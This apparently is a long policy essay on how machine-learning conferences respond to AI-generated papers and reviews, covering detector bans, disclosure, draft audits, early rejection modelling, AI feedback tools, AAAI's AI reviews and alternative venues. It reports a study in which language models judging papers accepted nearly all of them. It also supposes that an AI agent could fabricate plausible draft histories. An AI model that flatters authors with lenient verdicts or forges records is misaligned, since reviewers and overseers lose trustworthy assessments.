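The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track, who used a detector to enforce a ban on AI-written text, make a fairly narrow case for human writing. They accept that thoughtful use of AI can make research more productive, but see little benefit to the community from using it heavily to write argumentative papers. Such a paper usually has no proof or experiment for readers to test, so the argument is the whole contribution. The track also required its reviewers to promise not to write their reviews with AI, mainly to protect confidentiality.

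Writing can also expose mistakes, because an author who has to explain why one step follows from another may discover that it doesn't. But people can paraphrase a model's text without understanding it, and a careful author can check every claim in text that a model wrote. Human writing is therefore only weak evidence that somebody checked the work.

A ban seems defensible for position papers but hard to justify for technical ones, where disclosure makes more sense. The main problem with disclosure is that it depends on the honesty of people whose conduct is in question. Authors will also understate their use of AI if reviewers mark them down for admitting it.

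ICLR's sample statement partly deals with this by having authors name the listed tasks for which they did *not* use AI. An author who hides such use must then make a false statement, which ICLR can punish without deciding whether the use itself was acceptable. The sample also has authors describe how they checked the model's work, for example by having two people test the code. This is probably the most useful part of the disclosure, because reviewers can ask about those checks.

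### Draft histories as proof of authorship

The NeurIPS chairs asked some authors for earlier drafts after their papers got high detector scores. A conference could go further and require all authors to keep dated drafts, a history of code changes, experiment logs and their conversations with language models.

A doctoral student who tested a method for shrinking language models on Swahili text might have a record showing a research question in March, failed runs in April, and a table in May that she corrected after finding an error in Claude's plotting code. If someone asked a model for a complete paper, the record might show nine finished pages appearing in one evening.

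Experiment logs would often be more useful than drafts, because they could show that somebody ran the experiments. Neither would show that the results are correct or the method is new.

Keeping such a record burdens honest authors. If assembling it took one hour for each of the 42,632 papers counted at ICLR 2027, authors would spend about 21 working years in total. Some people write offline or on paper, and others start a clean file once they know what they want to say, which can look just like pasting in a model's text. Drafts also contain authors' names and candid comments between colleagues, so only the organisers could see them without breaking double-blind review.

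The records are also easy to fake. Authors can set the dates themselves in many version-control systems, and an AI agent that can write a paper can presumably write plausible earlier drafts of it. Requiring authors to upload drafts to the conference's server during the project would make the dates reliable, but would not prove who wrote the drafts. It would also exclude people who did not decide to submit until a month before the deadline.

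A universal requirement therefore seems hard to justify. It would be better to let authors offer their records when a chair has a specific reason for doubt, and to audit a few other papers at random. If ICLR audited 5% of its 2027 papers at 20 minutes each, the work would take about 710 hours, and someone with ten submissions would have a 40% chance of being audited at least once. The organisers could also ask authors a few questions about the paper, since a fake history wouldn't help them explain the notation.

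### Rejecting weak papers sooner

Puerto, who found clear faults in four of 12 papers, wants conferences to reject such papers before anyone writes a full review. He argues that reviewers at most venues assume good faith and discover the problems only after hours of work. ACL gives reviewers the first two days to check whether a paper deserves a full review, and he would like other conferences to do the same, provided that organisers act on what reviewers report.

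Rejecting papers for clear faults carries little risk to good research, but may not save reviewers much work. ICLR had desk-rejected about 4% of its 2027 submissions by early November, which spared reviewers roughly 5,000 of 130,000 reviews. An October 2026 proposal would save far more by having area chairs reject about half of their papers without sending them to reviewers.

AAAI (2025) announced a less drastic version for its 2026 conference. Under this process, every paper first went to three reviewers. AAAI rejected papers with sufficiently negative reviews about six weeks after the deadline and assigned extra reviewers to the rest. The new reviewers could not see the earlier reviews until they had submitted their own.

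The number of reviews that a two-stage process needs is

$$R=N\,[k_1+(1-q)\,k_2],$$

where *N* is the number of papers, *k*₁ is the number of reviews each paper gets at first, *q* is the share rejected early, and *k*₂ is the number of further reviews for each remaining paper. If area chairs do the first sort alone, *k*₁ is zero.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 2,500 are good, and has room to accept 2,500. If the first step wrongly rejects 10% of the good papers, it loses 250, and if it wrongly rejects 30%, it loses 750. But ordinary review also rejects many good papers, so we need to compare how many good papers each process finally accepts.

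The table gives rough estimates. They assume that two human reviewers' scores for a paper have a correlation of 0.15, the same as in the earlier comparison of human and AI reviewers, and that scores and quality both follow bell curves. The conference accepts the remaining papers with the highest average review scores.

| Process | Reviews | Good papers rejected at the first step | Good papers accepted |
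|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviews for every paper | 40,000 | 0 | 1,410 |
| Three reviews each, then two more for the better half | 40,000 | 480 | 1,470 |
| Area chairs reject half, judging as well as one reviewer, and the rest get four reviews | 20,000 | 750 | 1,360 |
| A lottery removes half, and the rest get four reviews | 20,000 | 1,250 | 1,050 |

If area chairs judged papers as well as a single reviewer does, the conference would wrongly reject 750 good papers at the first step but accept only about 50 fewer good papers in the end. Full review would have rejected many of the 750 anyway, and other good papers would take the places of the rest. The conference would save 20,000 reviews, or about 30 working years at three hours each. Sorting the papers would take the area chairs less than two working years at 20 minutes per paper.

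A 20-minute reading may not be as informative as a review. If it were no better than the lottery, the conference would lose about 360 good papers compared with full review. A quick reading probably also favours fluent prose, which language models are best at producing. Even the interpretability workshop's chairs, who are specialists, struggled to make sense of many abstracts.

In this example, a process like AAAI's uses as many reviews as giving every paper four, but it accepts about 60 more good papers because it concentrates reviews on the papers most likely to matter. It would use a fifth fewer reviews than giving every paper five.

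Early rejection has other drawbacks. AAAI did not let authors reply if their papers were rejected in the first phase, so they could not correct a reviewer's misunderstanding. They could also submit to another venue sooner, which shifts some of the saved reviewing work to reviewers there.

A single biased reviewer also matters more when only three decide. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that AAAI used to prevent some deals between reviewers. Under the usual method, 950 pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers would have been assigned them in the first phase. The new method produced no such pairs and kept 97.2% of the achievable match between papers and reviewers' expertise.

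Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has guaranteed review only to submissions that come with a qualified reviewer or chair. This person, who need not be an author, must vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a top conference, and can vouch for at most two papers. People who systematically endorse poor work risk a ban. Papers without a sponsor enter a lottery for any remaining reviews.

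Vouching for a paper puts the sponsor's reputation at stake, which gives them a reason to read it first. A stranger may struggle to find a sponsor for an AI-generated paper, but a newcomer may also struggle to find one for a good paper. The lottery then gives that good paper the same chance as a worthless one, which an area chair could probably avoid by reading both quickly.

### AI feedback before submission

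Conferences are also using AI to improve papers and reviews. Google's Gemini-based Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) splits a paper into sections and comments on each before the authors submit it. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that the tool processed about 4,500 papers for ICML in January 2026, typically in about half an hour each.

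Of the 869 authors who answered a survey, 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experiments, 31% said they had run new experiments because of its comments.

These results are encouraging, since authors who spend an hour repairing a proof have presumably found something wrong with it. But responding was voluntary, and there was about one response for every five papers. Google researchers also helped write the report. It doesn't compare the papers with similar ones that had no AI feedback, so it can't show whether reviewers noticed any improvement.

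In September, ICLR offered its 2027 authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which comments on their papers. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, say the aim is to give all authors equal access to capable models. Each author could use the tool on one paper. Only the authors see the comments, and Google promised to delete the papers and not to train models on them. The organisers warn that the tool sometimes flags correct statements and misses real errors.

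The tool is unlikely to reduce the number of AI-generated papers, because somebody who understands neither the paper nor the comments can ask a model to make the revisions, then submit a more convincing version. It could do more about AI-plagiarised papers if it showed authors the earlier methods closest to their own. An honest author who had unwittingly restated one would then find out before submitting. However, the published survey results don't cover originality.

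### Official AI reviews

AAAI went further in 2026 and gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which they built around a model from OpenAI. It worked in five steps:

1. **Examine the paper.** The model assessed its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work.
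2. **Draft a review.** It combined the findings into a list of strengths and weaknesses.
3. **Criticise the draft.** It looked for unsupported claims, missing details and contradictions with the paper.
4. **Revise.** It corrected the problems it had found.
5. **Check quality.** Another automated check looked for problems such as revealed author names, and a person inspected the serious ones.

The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid. The reviews were clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

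AAAI then surveyed authors and committee members, who returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and make technical errors.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would likely have caught. Only 13.8% had changed their view of a paper because of the AI review.

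Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to answer. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because a review without a score can't directly get their paper rejected. The survey is good evidence that people found the comments useful, but not that AAAI made better decisions.

Verma objects that language models are too kind to be trusted as reviewers. He had six OpenAI models judge 137 manuscripts from ACL's 2017 conference, which accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. In his tests, the models strongly favoured values such as tolerance and benevolence, which suit a helpful assistant better than a sceptical referee.

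Those models are now old, and he gave them no target acceptance rate, so newer models or firmer instructions might do better. His result is a good reason not to let a model accept or reject papers, but it matters less for AAAI's system, which only supplied comments.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to stop producing AI reviews until somebody shows that the reviews preserve a range of expert opinion and that authors can't easily manipulate them. Even then, they argue, the field would have to decide who is accountable for a bad review. They cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. At AAAI, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future, but they had just seen some AI reviews, and they could find them useful without wanting them to be official.

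One AI review without a score avoids most of these dangers, since human reviewers still provide the range of opinions and the verdict. The AI review might be most useful before human review, as a list of possible errors for an area chair to check. That could make a 20-minute reading more reliable for under a dollar per paper, though nobody seems to have tested it.

AI can also comment on the reviews. ACL Rolling Review is trying a tool, REVAS, that is given only the reviewer's draft and flags vague or unsupported comments. In its first trial, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The tool's own scores for the reviews rose after reviewers edited them, so it is still unclear whether authors find the edited reviews better.

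Better evidence may come from NeurIPS's 2026 experiment, which randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with an open-ended assistant or with a more structured one. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes a separate study of how useful and accurate AI reviews are.

### Separate venues

Some researchers would rather keep machine-made papers away from human reviewers altogether. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, suggests three new kinds of venue, partly in jest:

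- **A print-only journal.** Authors would write everything by hand, including the plots. Somebody could still copy out a model's paper, but it would be tedious.
- **A fully automatic journal.** AI would review every submission and decide within minutes, and a modest fee would cover the cost.
- **A retrospective conference.** Nobody could submit. A committee would invite researchers whose work from the past year or so had proved influential.

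The automatic journal is the most relevant to AI-generated papers. Raffel argues that papers written with little or no human effort may not deserve human reviews, but he doesn't consider all of them worthless. When he gave a coding agent a few example papers and an outline of the research process, it produced a plausible submission after a few hours of computing. He also notes that reputable conferences have accepted papers from more elaborate systems.

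If AI can produce work of that quality, some of it is worth reading, and its users need somewhere to publish it without hiding how it was made. An experiment that rules out a promising idea could save another group weeks of work, even if AI wrote the whole paper. A separate journal would publish such work labelled as AI-written, without three volunteers having to spend an afternoon reviewing it. Judging by AAAI's costs, the fee could be a few dollars.

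An automatic journal for AI-generated papers probably wouldn't reduce the reviewing load at ICLR or NeurIPS by much. People who submit unchecked papers usually want a prestigious acceptance, which the journal couldn't offer. They would also have to label their work as AI-generated and give up their chance at a main conference. Authors could tailor their papers to the AI reviewers, which tend to make the same mistakes, so acceptance would show only that a paper met basic standards.

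The retrospective conference resembles Hiemstra's proposal for invited speakers and has the same drawback for unknown researchers. However, waiting a year would give the committee some evidence of which papers had proved useful.

### What universities and employers reward

A more fundamental view is that the problem comes from how universities and employers reward publication, and that conferences are treating only its symptoms. In their June 2026 letter, the editors of ACL Rolling Review wrote that solutions would need input from "the academic world as a whole", especially to address the underlying causes. Researchers would be much less tempted to use AI to write extra papers faster if those papers brought no reward.

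Universities can also investigate in ways that a conference can't, such as by questioning a student or looking at laboratory records, and they can discipline somebody without rejecting the work of innocent co-authors. NeurIPS can already inform an author's institution about plagiarism. ICML keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules and may share that list with other organisations on request.

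Changing the rewards would take much longer than changing a conference's rules, and conferences can't wait for it. A university that stopped counting papers before its competitors did might put its graduates at a disadvantage when they applied elsewhere. Universities also depend on conferences for clear rules. In the case of the serial workshop submitter, the Oxford college wanted to know whether the workshops had forbidden AI-generated papers.

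Employers could start on their own by limiting candidates to their three best papers, reading those, and asking about them in the interview. A long list of unchecked papers would then gain a candidate nothing, and employers, who have a strong interest in knowing, would find out if a candidate could not explain their own results.
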